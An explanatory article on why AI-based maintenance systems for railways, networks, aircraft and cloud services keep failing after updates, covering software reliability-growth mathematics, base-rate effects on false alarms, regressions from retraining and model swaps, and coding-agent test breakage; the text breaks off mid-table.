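# Why AI maintenance systems keep failing after updates, and how operators of critical infrastructure should plan for it

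## What is an AI maintenance system, and what does an update change?

An AI maintenance system is software that monitors equipment or services and predicts, diagnoses or repairs their faults. Part of its behaviour is learned from examples, such as sensor histories, old repair records or the text used to train a language model, rather than set by rules an engineer wrote. Railways use these systems to find damaged track, airlines to detect failing aircraft parts, phone companies to keep masts from overloading, and cloud providers to trace outages through thousands of interdependent programs.

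An update is any change to a system in service, such as retraining a model, moving a warning threshold, rewording instructions or replacing the underlying software. Operators and suppliers make these changes constantly. Most updates fix something, but the systems still make errors, and some fail in ways that nobody tested for. The causes depend a good deal on what the system does and which part of it changed.

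### The maintenance loop

Almost every AI maintenance system runs some version of the same loop: observe the equipment, diagnose what is wrong, act, and verify that the action worked. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in cloud operations, divides the loop into six stages: detecting a problem, grouping the alerts and assigning an owner, locating the likely source, explaining the mechanism, repairing it, and learning from the result. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists eight because it treats approval and verification as separate stages.

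Verification is the easiest stage to do badly. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new release of a payment program that stores objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls, checkout pages retry their requests, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the program lowers response times for a while but doesn't remove the cause. A maintenance system that checked response times a minute after the restart would wrongly record a success. Rolling back to the previous release removes the cause, but recovery is complete only once the service is back within its target and the queues have drained.

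*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a design for Microsoft's Azure network in which a separate agent verifies repairs. After each repair, the agent runs health checks, compares the device's state with the state expected under the repair plan, and monitors the device for a set period. It triggers a rollback if the checks fail.

### Three kinds of system

Predictive models use sensor data to estimate which equipment is likely to fail. In February 2025 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York's subway, announced a pilot of such a model with Google. Staff mounted ordinary smartphones on subway cars to record vibration and sound. The model flagged stretches of track with suspicious readings, and inspectors checked them in person. Their findings then became training data. According to the MTA (2025), the pilot collected 335 million sensor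 readings and 1,200 hours of audio, and the system identified 92% of the defect locations that inspectors had found. The 92% figure comes from a Google executive quoted in the announcement and is given without a count of false alarms.

Rule-based automatic recovery follows conditions and responses that engineers set in advance. The American utility Entergy has nearly 400 "self-healing networks", in which automatic switches detect a problem on a power line and reroute electricity around it, often within seconds. Hooks (2026), writing for the company in *Self-Healing Networks Improve Reliability for More Than 500,000 Customers*, reports that 293 such events in 2025 spared customers 188,792 interruptions. Hooks does not mention AI or a learned component, so the Entergy networks are evidence about automation rather than AI maintenance systems. They are still a useful baseline, because much critical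 infrastructure already recovers from familiar faults without AI.

A maintenance agent is an AI maintenance system that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own sequence of actions. Deutsche Telekom has run one, the RAN Guardian, on its German mobile network since November 2025. According to the company, one component searches public sources for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another works out whether nearby antennas can carry the traffic and monitors them live. A third makes changes, such as reallocating network capacity, and records what it did and what followed. Deutsche Telekom (2026) says the agent triggered over 100 remediation actions on its own in its first month. For the February carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance, and only five reached peak load and needed adjusting. These are the operator's own figures, published jointly with its supplier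 Google Cloud, and they do not include the number of actions that were wrong or unnecessary.

In practice, a single system can combine these kinds. Computer Weekly's *SMRT taps AI and analytics to predict rail faults* (2026) describes a platform at the Singapore rail operator SMRT that predicts failures and includes a chatbot for maintenance staff. Some SMRT engineers are already writing agents for it. *Agentic Self-Healing* recommends using fixed rules for known failures and language models only for incidents whose diagnosis needs context.

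Systems called "agents" differ widely in what they are allowed to do. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems from the research literature, classifying each by what it did when its developers evaluated it. Fourteen only advised a human, six could choose their own queries but not change anything, and two could make changes within narrow limits. Neither of those two came with a controlled comparison showing better outcomes in live service.

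### What an update can alter

The model is only one of the parts that people change.

| Part | Example of a change | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | A new model version after further training | The supplier, or the operator's data scientists |
| Training data | Inspectors' findings join the examples for the next training run | The operator's staff, in the course of normal work |
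| Data files | A new equipment list, network map or service catalogue | The operator's engineers, or an automatic feed |
| Prompts and written procedures | New wording in a language model's instructions | The supplier or the operator, sometimes on the agent's suggestion |
| Tools | A new command for restarting a router | A software team on either side |
| Settings | A different warning threshold or level of authority | The operator, or the system itself |
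| Surrounding software | A new operating system, cloud platform or sensor firmware | Often a third party |

Some of these changes look trivial but have large effects. For example, an engineer can change a failure predictor's threshold in seconds, without retraining it. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) tested a predictor on a naval system from the shipbuilder Fincantieri while varying one threshold between 1.5 and 10.5. In one scenario, values between 7.5 and 9 gave a good balance between predicted failures and false alarms, but a poor choice could produce too many false alarms.

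Other changes come from outside the operator. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model when it was announced in early 2025, but was switched to Gemini 2.5 before it entered service. The same switch today would be an update that replaced the agent's underlying model with one the operator had not trained.

A change to the agent's tools is a less obvious kind of update. In Malik's design, each tool has its own version number, and the planning agent searches a registry for tools that fit the incident. Teams can therefore add a capability without touching the agent's code, but this also means the agent's behaviour can change while its code stays the same. The system also adjusts a setting automatically, lowering the agent's authority for a type of incident if repairs for that type fail too often.

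Written procedures matter because agents work from them. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an agent that follows runbooks, the step-by-step instructions that engineers use during an incident. After engineers resolve the incident, the agent compares its first assessment with what they did and suggests edits to the runbook, which change what the agent will do next time if they are accepted.

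### Retraining, learning in operation and stored notes

People often say that a maintenance system "learns from experience", which can mean three quite different things.

With periodic retraining, engineers collect new data, train a new version away from the live system, and release it. The weights stay fixed between releases, so engineers can test each new version before releasing it and go back to the old one if needed.

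A system that learns during operation adjusts its own weights or thresholds as data comes in, so there may be no distinct moment when an update happens. A simple case is a threshold that follows recent history. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues, 2025) sets an early-warning level for each sensor on a large pump at the 95th percentile of its past readings. A live system that kept recalculating that level would change what it counts as abnormal every day. If the pump slowly deteriorated and its readings rose, the level would rise too.

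Storing notes does not change the model's weights. The agent writes down what it found in one incident and retrieves the note when a similar one occurs. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a playbook of diagnostic instructions and a script that watches for the same symptoms after each incident, so every incident adds new code to the agent's own operation. Across 11 applications, this approach cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%.

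*OpsAgent* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested retraining and notes, separately and together, in one diagnostic system, using a public benchmark of incidents from telecoms, banking and online-market software. The system fully solved 8.3% of the test cases with neither method, 10.5% with retraining alone, 12.8% with notes alone, and 16.5% with both. These are low scores on a hard benchmark, and one experiment does not settle which method is better in general. But an operator of this system who logged only model versions would have no record of changes to the notes, which improved the score more than retraining did in this test.

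Notes can also become outdated. OpsAgent keeps notes only from cases it diagnosed correctly, and when two notes conflict, the newer one replaces the older. This replacement helps only once a newer note exists. Zhao and colleagues warn that a procedure that was safe when recorded can become unsafe after the equipment or software changes. A proper rollback of such an agent therefore has to restore its notes as well as its model.

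### Faults, failures and errors

A fault is a defect that can cause a failure under some conditions. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering the service it should. In the payment example, the unlimited cache is the fault and the stalled checkout is the failure. The fault is latent between the release and the first stall because it has not yet caused a failure. During that time, someone who watched only the service would have no reason to suspect it.

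Engineers also use "error" for the bad internal state between the two, here the filling memory. For AI systems, the error rate is a more useful measure. It is the share of decisions that are wrong, whereas the failure rate is the number of failures per unit of operating time, and the two rates can differ greatly. Luo and colleagues ran OpsAgent at the computer maker Lenovo for 53 days, and it correctly diagnosed 84% of the 10,492 incidents it handled. That is an error rate of about 16%, or about 30 wrong diagnoses a day. These may have caused few failures, because engineers read the reports and made the repairs themselves. An agent with the same error rate and permission to act could have a very different failure rate.

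The 84% also combines routine and non-routine incidents. OpsAgent was right on 97% of the routine incidents, which made up roughly 70% of the total, but on only 54% of the rest.

A predictive system can err by warning about sound equipment (a false alarm) or by not warning before equipment fails (a missed failure). The counts of each depend partly on the scoring rules. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a failure as missed if the warning lapses at any point in the set period before the breakdown, even if the alarm sounded earlier. A more lenient rule would give the same model a better score.

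### Why 99% accuracy says little

Because most equipment works most of the time, a model's false alarms can outnumber the failures it catches. Suppose an operator has 10,000 assets, of which 10 will fail this month. A model that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the sound assets will catch 9 failures and raise about 100 false alarms.

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
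| Warning | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| No warning | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 9,899 of 10,000 assets correctly, an accuracy of 99%. But only 9 of its 109 warnings, about 8%, are correct. A program that never issued a warning would detect no failures, yet it would have a higher accuracy of 99.9% because it would classify 9,990 assets correctly.

In general, if a share *p* of assets will fail, and the model catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of warnings that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. The model in the example would have to flag only 0.09% of sound assets, about a tenth of the original figure, for half of its warnings to be correct.

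Test results mislead when failures are more common in the test than in the field. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports a model that caught 24 of 25 engines in need of maintenance and wrongly flagged 3 of 75 healthy ones. 89% of its warnings were right, but a quarter of the engines in the test needed maintenance. At the same rates, in the fleet of 10,000 with 10 failures, the model would raise about 400 false alarms, and only about 2% of its warnings would be right.

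The pump study by Alghtus and colleagues shows the accuracy problem in real data. One of their models scored 97–99% accuracy but caught between none and two thirds of the early warnings, depending on the sensor. Another model scored 100%, but the researchers had defined the warnings by applying thresholds to the same readings the model received, so it only had to learn those thresholds.

Live results from a well-run fleet have the opposite weakness, because few failures occur. *Aura* (2026) describes a model that monitored aircraft at China Southern Airlines for over two months and 13,000 flights. It raised no false alarms and one critical alert, which maintenance records later confirmed. That is a good false-alarm record, but one confirmed failure is not enough to establish what share of failures the model would catch.

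A model with 8% genuine warnings can still be useful. It narrows the search from 10,000 assets to 109, and staff would make about 12 inspections for each real problem they found. *Aura* cites a Boeing estimate that one valid detection saves the airline around $50,000, so the inspections would pay for themselves if each cost less than about $4,000. But if a maintenance agent acted on the warnings without an inspection first, it would carry out about 100 unnecessary interventions a month on working equipment.

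## Why do faults remain after years of fixes?

Software usually fails less often as engineers find and remove its faults, a trend known as reliability growth. This growth is fast at first and then slows, so a system can still fail after years of fixes. Most of the slowdown comes from the order in which faults appear, and it would happen even if every fix were perfect. In practice, some fixes are wrong, updates introduce new faults, and the learned part of an AI maintenance system has its own problems.

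### Diminishing returns

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports test results for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the average time to the next failure was estimated at 289 units using a statistical model. By the 130th failure, the system had run for nearly 12 times as long (74,364 units), but the estimated average time to the next failure was less than four times as long (1,054 units).

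A program starts with many faults, and some cause failures far more often than others. Those show up early, so engineers soon remove them. The rest take longer to find, and removing each one helps less because it caused few failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw this pattern consistently in their work, and they point out that better statistical models can't overcome it. A program that rarely fails gives engineers little information about its remaining faults.

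### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The best-known evidence is E. N. Adams's 1984 analysis of faults in IBM software. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) summarises his data. In stable IBM products, the most troublesome faults each caused a failure about once in 18 months of use, and the least troublesome less than once in 5,000 years. More than half the faults each caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years. Engineers could therefore remove over 60% of the faults yet lower the product's failure rate by less than 3%.

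The 5,000 years are years of use added up over many machines. If 1,000 sites run the same program, a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of use will cause a failure at one of them about every five years. Each site can reasonably regard the fault as negligible, while the supplier keeps receiving reports of failures that nobody has seen before. About a third of the faults in Adams's data were this rare, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

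Adams concluded from this that once a program has had hundreds of months of use, most users do better to fix a newly found fault when it causes them trouble than to install every fix in advance, because fixes can introduce faults too. That advice doesn't apply to security holes, because Adams treated failures as random events, while attackers deliberately look for the rare conditions that trigger them.

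The data are old and sparse. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2020) calls the data set tiny but notes that it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had those figures because it charged customers by machine use. Without usage figures, we can't tell whether a fault that appears once a year is a rare fault in a busy program or a common fault in one that hardly anyone runs.

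Some further support comes from *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999), which describes two releases of a large commercial system divided into hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no faults in operation. This was probably because testers had examined those modules thoroughly, although the researchers had no record of testing effort to check this. They do not claim that the result holds for other systems, but it is still a good reason not to treat a long list of completed fixes as proof that a product is now reliable or that it is bad.

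### A limit on the remaining failure rate

In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how bad the remaining faults could be. Their research was part of a safety programme for the British nuclear industry, which needed cautious predictions over long periods.

Suppose a fault causes failures at random, at an average rate of *x* per hour of use, and engineers remove it the first time it causes one. The probability that it survives *T* hours is exp(−*xT*). If it survives, it still causes failures at rate *x*, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* hours is *x* exp(−*xT*).

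This contribution is small for very frequent faults, which engineers have almost certainly removed by then, and for very rare faults, which are probably still present but are rarely triggered. It is largest for faults of intermediate frequency, as these figures for *T* = 10,000 hours show.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it survives 10,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours afterwards |
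|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 37% | 36.8 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 90% | 9.0 |
| Once in 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1.0 |

The expected contribution of a fault with rate *x*, *x* exp(−*xT*), is largest when its derivative with respect to *x*, (1 − *xT*) exp(−*xT*), is zero. This happens at *x* = 1/*T*, so no fault can be expected to contribute more than 1/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718, whatever its rate. If the program began with *N* faults, their combined expected contribution is at most *N*/(*eT*).

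With 100 initial faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 0.0037 failures an hour, or about one every 272 hours. Halving it takes another 10,000 hours. Reducing it to one failure a year would take about 322,000 hours in total, or nearly 37 years for a single installation. A hundred installations that share fixes and use the program in the same way would together reach 322,000 hours in about 19 weeks.

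The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every fault has the most damaging rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate would be about a quarter of the bound. They also compared the bound with real data. In an experiment on three programs with 31 known faults between them, most times to failure were longer than the bound predicted, and a faulty fix caused the one that fell far short. In records from a telephone switch, the average time between failures was sometimes over ten times longer than the bound predicted. It dropped after the supplier installed switches at new sites, apparently because different settings and patterns of use brought out new faults.

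Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, independently reached a similar result using mathematics from thermodynamics. They argue that the failure rate of a large system tends to follow a curve proportional to 1/*T*, rather than just staying below it, because large systems have faults of so many different sizes.

Their analysis also covers code that seldom runs. A routine used in one operation out of 1,000 contributes about as many failures as a similar routine used in all of them, because its lack of testing offsets its rare use. Each time the rare routine runs, it is therefore about 1,000 times as likely to fail as the common one. Much of the software for emergencies seldom runs, such as the code that switches a control room to its backup site, and operators need it most when something else has already gone wrong.

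### Changes in use and slow diagnosis

The simple bound assumes that the pattern of use never changes, that engineers correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that each correction removes one fault without affecting anything else. Bishop and Bloomfield consider what happens when these assumptions do not hold.

Suppose a program has four modes of use, such as summer, winter, storm and maintenance shutdown, with 25 faults in each. If it spends 2,500 hours in every mode, the bound at the end is the same as before, because 25/(*e* × 2,500) equals 100/(*e* × 10,000). But if the program first enters storm mode after 7,500 hours in the other modes, engineers will not yet have removed any of the storm faults. The failure rate jumps, then falls again as they fix those faults. These jumps average out over a long enough period, but that doesn't help an operator facing its first severe storm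 since installing the software.

Brady and colleagues describe the same effect in testing. One team improves a program quickly and then finds almost nothing more, but a second team often finds several important faults soon after taking over. The first team had removed only the faults that its tests could reach.

Slow diagnosis is easier to add to the formula. If a fault must cause *d* failures before engineers identify and correct it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(*eT*). At three failures per fault, the bound in the example worsens from one failure every 272 hours to one every 91 hours.

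In the earlier payment example, restarting the program restored the service for a while but left the unlimited cache in place. A maintenance agent that restarts programs quickly could shorten outages but also increase the number of failures before anyone finds the cause. The operator can avoid that trade-off by logging each restart as an undiagnosed failure and assigning someone to explain the repeated ones.

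### Fixes that add faults

Some software fixes are themselves wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, a 2011 study by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined fixes for faults found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of several processes running at once, 39% were incorrect. Unfamiliarity with the code was part of the problem, as programmers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

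An incorrect fix may leave the old fault in place or introduce another. Either way, one more fault needs fixing. If this happens with probability *r*, fixing *N* faults leaves *rN* more, fixing those leaves *r*²*N*, and so on. The total is *N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which equals *N*/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. For 100 initial faults, the total is 118 if *r* is 15% and 164 if *r* is 39%. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines real sequences of this kind, in which fixing one fault created another that also needed fixing.

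These totals are manageable over a long period, but the risk is higher just after a fix. A fault introduced by the fix has had little time to cause a failure and be found, so the bound on its contribution to the failure rate is 1/(*eS*), where *S* is the number of hours since the fix. After 100 hours, that one fault could add up to 0.0037 failures an hour, which is as much as the bound for all 100 original faults after 10,000 hours of use. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that in a safety-critical system nobody can put a limit in advance on the harm from a bad fix. Operators can become confident in a fix only by running the software for a long time without seeing it fail.

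Brady and colleagues note that many developers rerun all their automated tests after each change, which catches new faults in any part of the program that the tests cover. The tests still miss faults in the rest of the program.

Fixes may also become harder as a system ages. Qodo's *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026), a report from a vendor with an interest in selling code review, found that 29% of the bugs it examined were fixed within a week. These were often trivial mistakes, such as a wrong default value. Bugs that remained for months included timing faults and errors that the program silently ignored. If this pattern holds generally, the faults left in an old system include many of the type that Yin and colleagues found programmers were most likely to fix incorrectly.

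If a system has only its original faults, its failure rate can keep falling as engineers remove them. Regular updates, however, keep adding new faults. Suppose updates add two faults a month, and engineers remove each one only after it causes a failure. At first there are few faults and few failures, so faults build up until two of them cause a failure each month. Engineers are then removing faults as fast as updates add them, and the failure rate levels off. In the long run, the failure rate equals the rate at which updates add faults.

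If each of these faults takes 50 months on average to cause a failure, the system will settle at about 100 latent faults. If a fraction *r* of fixes are faulty, the failure rate rises to 2/(1 − *r*) a month, or 2.5 if one fix in five is wrong. Very rare faults of the kind Adams described may not cause a failure within the system's life, so they accumulate.

This is the main reason a regularly updated system may not become steadily more reliable, even after years of fixes. A faster repair team shortens each outage but doesn't change the long-run number of failures. To reduce that number, the operator or supplier has to introduce fewer faults or catch more of them before they cause a failure.

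The studies above concern fixes that people wrote, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to fixes written by AI, but the same arithmetic applies. If an AI coding tool halved the number of new faults per change but led a supplier to make three times as many changes, faults would enter 50% faster and the long-run failure rate would rise by the same proportion. An operator assessing such a tool needs to know both how many changes it leads to and how often those changes introduce faults.

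### What is different about a learned system

Much of an AI maintenance system is ordinary software, such as the programs that collect sensor data and send commands. The analysis so far applies directly to those parts, but less well to the learned model.

When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines of code and change them. A model's wrong answer comes from the combined effect of many weights, so there may be no single defect to remove. Engineers usually add examples of the missed case and retrain the model. This changes weights that the model also uses for other cases, and its performance on some of those cases may get worse.

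It is also unclear what *N* would mean for a model. Bishop and Bloomfield mention an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many, infinitely small faults, so correcting them one at a time would never lower the failure rate. A model whose errors are scattered thinly over a huge range of possible readings may be closer to this case than to a program with 100 separate faults. Retraining can do better than correcting errors one at a time because a new example can improve the model's answers to similar readings, but nobody can count the errors that remain.

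Some errors remain however much a system is trained, because sound and failing equipment can give the same readings. Suppose vibration averages 4 millimetres a second in sound pumps and 6 in failing pumps, and the readings for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator can only choose where to set the warning threshold.

| Threshold (mm/s) | Sound pumps wrongly flagged | Failing pumps missed |
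|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 6 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 84% |

Even a perfect model would do no better than this table, because a pump that reads 5 is equally likely to have come from either curve. The irreducible error is the lowest error rate that any method could reach with a given set of measurements.

The worst failures also tend to have the fewest examples. Operators replace critical parts before they break, so their records, like those from the China Southern trial, contain many healthy readings and few failures. If a type of failure occurs once in 5,000 machine-years, a fleet of 1,000 machines has a 55% chance of recording no examples of it in three years. Training a model on those records would not teach it that the failure's early signs are important.

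An operator can estimate how often entirely new types of failure will occur by counting the types that appear exactly once in its failure log and dividing by the hours covered. With 12 such types in 10,000 hours, it should expect a new type about every 830 hours. This is a version of the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. It works because a type of failure that occurs at rate *x* has probability *xT* exp(−*xT*) of appearing exactly once in *T* hours. Dividing that by *T* gives *x* exp(−*xT*), the expression Bishop and Bloomfield used for a fault that has not yet appeared. The estimate depends on how finely staff classify failures, and it assumes that the equipment and its use stay the same.

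### Will more data and stronger models solve this?

More data and better models reduce errors, and the improvement can be large for common failures. An operator with thousands of examples of worn bearings can expect a good model to recognise most new cases. Pooling records from many operators helps with less common failures too. But for a failure that occurs once in 5,000 machine-years, collecting 100 examples would take 10,000 machines 50 years, and few types of equipment stay in service unchanged for that long.

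More readings of the same kind also don't reduce the overlap. With a million extra vibration readings, the operator would know exactly where the two curves lie, but the curves would still cross. A different measurement can help. If the operator added a temperature sensor that separated healthy pumps from failing ones equally well, and its random variation was independent of the vibration sensor's, the best achievable error rate would fall from 16% to about 8%. In this situation, the money is better spent on the sensor than on a larger model.

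A better argument for stronger models is that they may not need examples of every failure. An engineer who understands how a pump works can recognise a dangerous condition without having seen it before, and a model that has learned from manuals, physics and other machines might do the same. Engineers can also simulate failures that have never happened, though only ones they have thought of. Both approaches could make scarce data much less of a problem, but the evidence on models is mixed so far. OpsAgent, which is built on language models, did far worse on Lenovo's non-routine incidents than on its routine ones, though newer models may well do better.

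Stronger models could also read a program's code and find faults before they cause a failure. This would get around the bound, which assumes that engineers learn of a fault only when it causes a failure. The benefit would depend on which faults the models find. On Adams's figures, removing 60 of the 100 faults in a mature product might lower the failure rate by less than 3%. If 15% of those fixes were wrong, they would leave about nine faults, and any new ones could cause failures far more often than the faults they replaced. A tool that fixed everything it found could therefore make a stable system less reliable for a time. It would do more good on new code, which still contains the faults that cause frequent failures, and on rare faults with consequences severe enough to justify the risk of a fix.

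Faults may also remain because operators give an improved model more to do. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers who replaced hardware with software to gain reliability often went on to use the software's flexibility to build a more complex product, which made design faults more likely. Similarly, an operator with a better maintenance model can keep it on the same task and have fewer errors, or give it more equipment to manage and more authority to act, which creates situations in which neither the model nor the software around it has been tested.

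## How can an update that helps on average cause new failures?

An update that makes a model more accurate overall usually makes some of its answers worse. A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Regressions don't show up in accuracy figures because those figures reflect only the total number of errors.

### The arithmetic of regressions

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95% to 96% because 3% of cases are newly right and 2% are newly wrong. Over 10,000 inspections, the update corrects 300 errors and introduces 200 new ones.

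| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The operator gets 300 corrections and 200 new errors. Half of the new version's errors are in cases that the old version got right.

An update changes accuracy by *g* − *r*, where *g* is the share of cases it newly gets right and *r* is the share it newly gets wrong. If accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, *r* could be anywhere from 0 to 4%, or up to 400 new errors per 10,000 cases. Measuring *r* requires running both versions on the same cases and comparing them answer by answer.

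New errors can do more harm than old ones because they occur where staff have learned to trust the system. Suppose a model makes 500 errors, all in areas where inspectors know it is weak. They catch 80% of these and miss 100. An update then fixes 300 of the errors but adds 200 new ones in areas where inspectors catch only 10%. They now miss 40 of the 200 remaining old errors and 180 of the new ones, or 220 in total. The update reduces the model's errors by a fifth but more than doubles the number that inspectors miss.

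Those catch rates are invented, but *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same effect in an early experiment. Paid online workers played a game in which an AI assistant judged whether objects were defective. Accepting its answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could decline the answer and earn nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. To make money, players had to learn which objects it misjudged, such as blue squares.

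Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Players did better than they would have with no update if the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had failed on, such as small blue squares, but worse if it failed on different objects. Performance levelled off again as players learned the new pattern of failures, so the disruption was at least partly temporary. The game gave players no way to judge an object by eye, whereas an experienced engineer might notice a strange diagnosis sooner.

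### Retraining moves a shared boundary

The pumps in the previous section vibrate at an average of 4 millimetres a second when sound and 6 when failing. Because the same threshold applies to every pump, retraining can correct some answers and make others wrong.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 sound pumps and 100 failing ones, and its model flags any reading above 5. Because sound pumps are far more common, retraining can reduce total errors by raising the threshold, say to 5.5. False alarms fall from 159 to 67, and missed failures rise from 16 to 31. Accuracy improves from 84% to 91%, but the model now misses 15 failures it used to catch.

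Most models use a boundary more complicated than a single threshold, and many different boundaries give about the same accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that ordinary training reduces the average error without constraining the answer to any particular case. An update can also make a model easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input, and a test on unaltered data would not reveal this.

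*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured regressions in image classifiers. It compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause regressions on about 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 caused regressions on about 3% of images.

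### Training on new data can overwrite old skills

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new data changes weights that a model needed for what it had already learned. For example, suppose a model multiplies the rise in a pump's vibration by 0.6 and issues a warning if the result is above 1. A rise of 2 scores 1.2, so the model warns. The operator then installs new pumps that vibrate more when healthy, and retrains the model only on their records. Many healthy pumps in those records show a rise of 2, so training lowers the weight to 0.4. On the older pumps, a rise of 2 now scores only 0.8, and the model misses failures it used to catch. Training did not penalize these misses because the new records included no older pumps.

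Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, but this makes training slower and protects only the situations that the old examples cover. The model would also need another input, such as the type of pump, to tell the old examples from the new ones.

Forgetting is also hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) describes a disagreement between two 2025 studies. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the shift in a model's outputs strongly predicted how much it forgot, while Chen and colleagues found this measure limited and inconsistent.

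Teaching a model new categories can also make it worse at recognizing old ones. Yan and colleagues replaced a classifier trained on 500 kinds of object with one trained on those and 500 more. They tested both on only the original 500 kinds. For 8% of the images, the old classifier was right and the new one was wrong. An operator that adds fault types to a diagnostic model should therefore retest it on the old types.

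### Other components depend on the old version's output

A better model can cause failures if the software around it was built for the old one. Suppose a failure predictor gives most failing pumps a score of 0.9, and another program opens a work order for any score above 0.8. A new predictor separates failing pumps from healthy ones more reliably, but gives most failing pumps a score of 0.7. The program then stops opening work orders for those pumps. Data files can cause similar failures. In November 2025, an oversized file disrupted much of Cloudflare's network.

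In a system built on a language model, the prompt is often the part most closely fitted to the old version. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept prompts fixed while switching between versions of several models. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query from 0 to 3, and an answer was correct if it matched a human's grade. These are some of the results for the simpler of two prompts.

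| Update | Change in accuracy on the two test sets (percentage points) | Judgements newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | −20.2 and −21.6 | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | −15.4 and −10.7 | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +13.0 and +16.9 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | +7.3 and +3.1 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | +1.6 and −0.4 | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but it must be a share of all judgements. GPT-4o Mini was right at most 60% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct answers could not have lowered accuracy by 20 points.

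The effect of an update depended on the prompt. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini sharply reduced accuracy with the simpler prompt, but raised it from 39% to 45% on one test set with a prompt that broke the task into questions. The researchers attributed 18% of the Gemini Flash regressions with the question-based prompt to answers in which the model's reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted it. An AI model classified the regressions, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

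These percentages do not transfer directly to maintenance. Most of the models matched the human grade only about half the time, which suggests that many cases were borderline and could easily change. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost the same overall accuracy, but individual answers may still have changed at random. The larger figures are still too big to dismiss, and an operator that changed models without retesting its prompts could see a similar drop.

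A regression in one component doesn't always make the final answer wrong. *RAGFlip* (2026) tested replacing a keyword search that supplied passages to a language model with newer search models. The old search had found a relevant passage for 6,484 questions, and each new search lost that passage for between 125 and 156 of them. Only 15% to 21% of those losses turned a right answer into a wrong one, mainly because the language model already got most of the questions wrong. Operators therefore need to test the whole system as well as the part they changed.

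### Agents that break working software

Maintenance agents can also cause regressions in the systems they repair. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because programmers can rerun a program's existing tests after each change. *TensorBench* (2026) measured how often agents' changes to a large program broke at least one existing test.

| Agent version | Changes that broke an existing test |
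|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 28.1% |
| Codex 5.4 | 36.7% |
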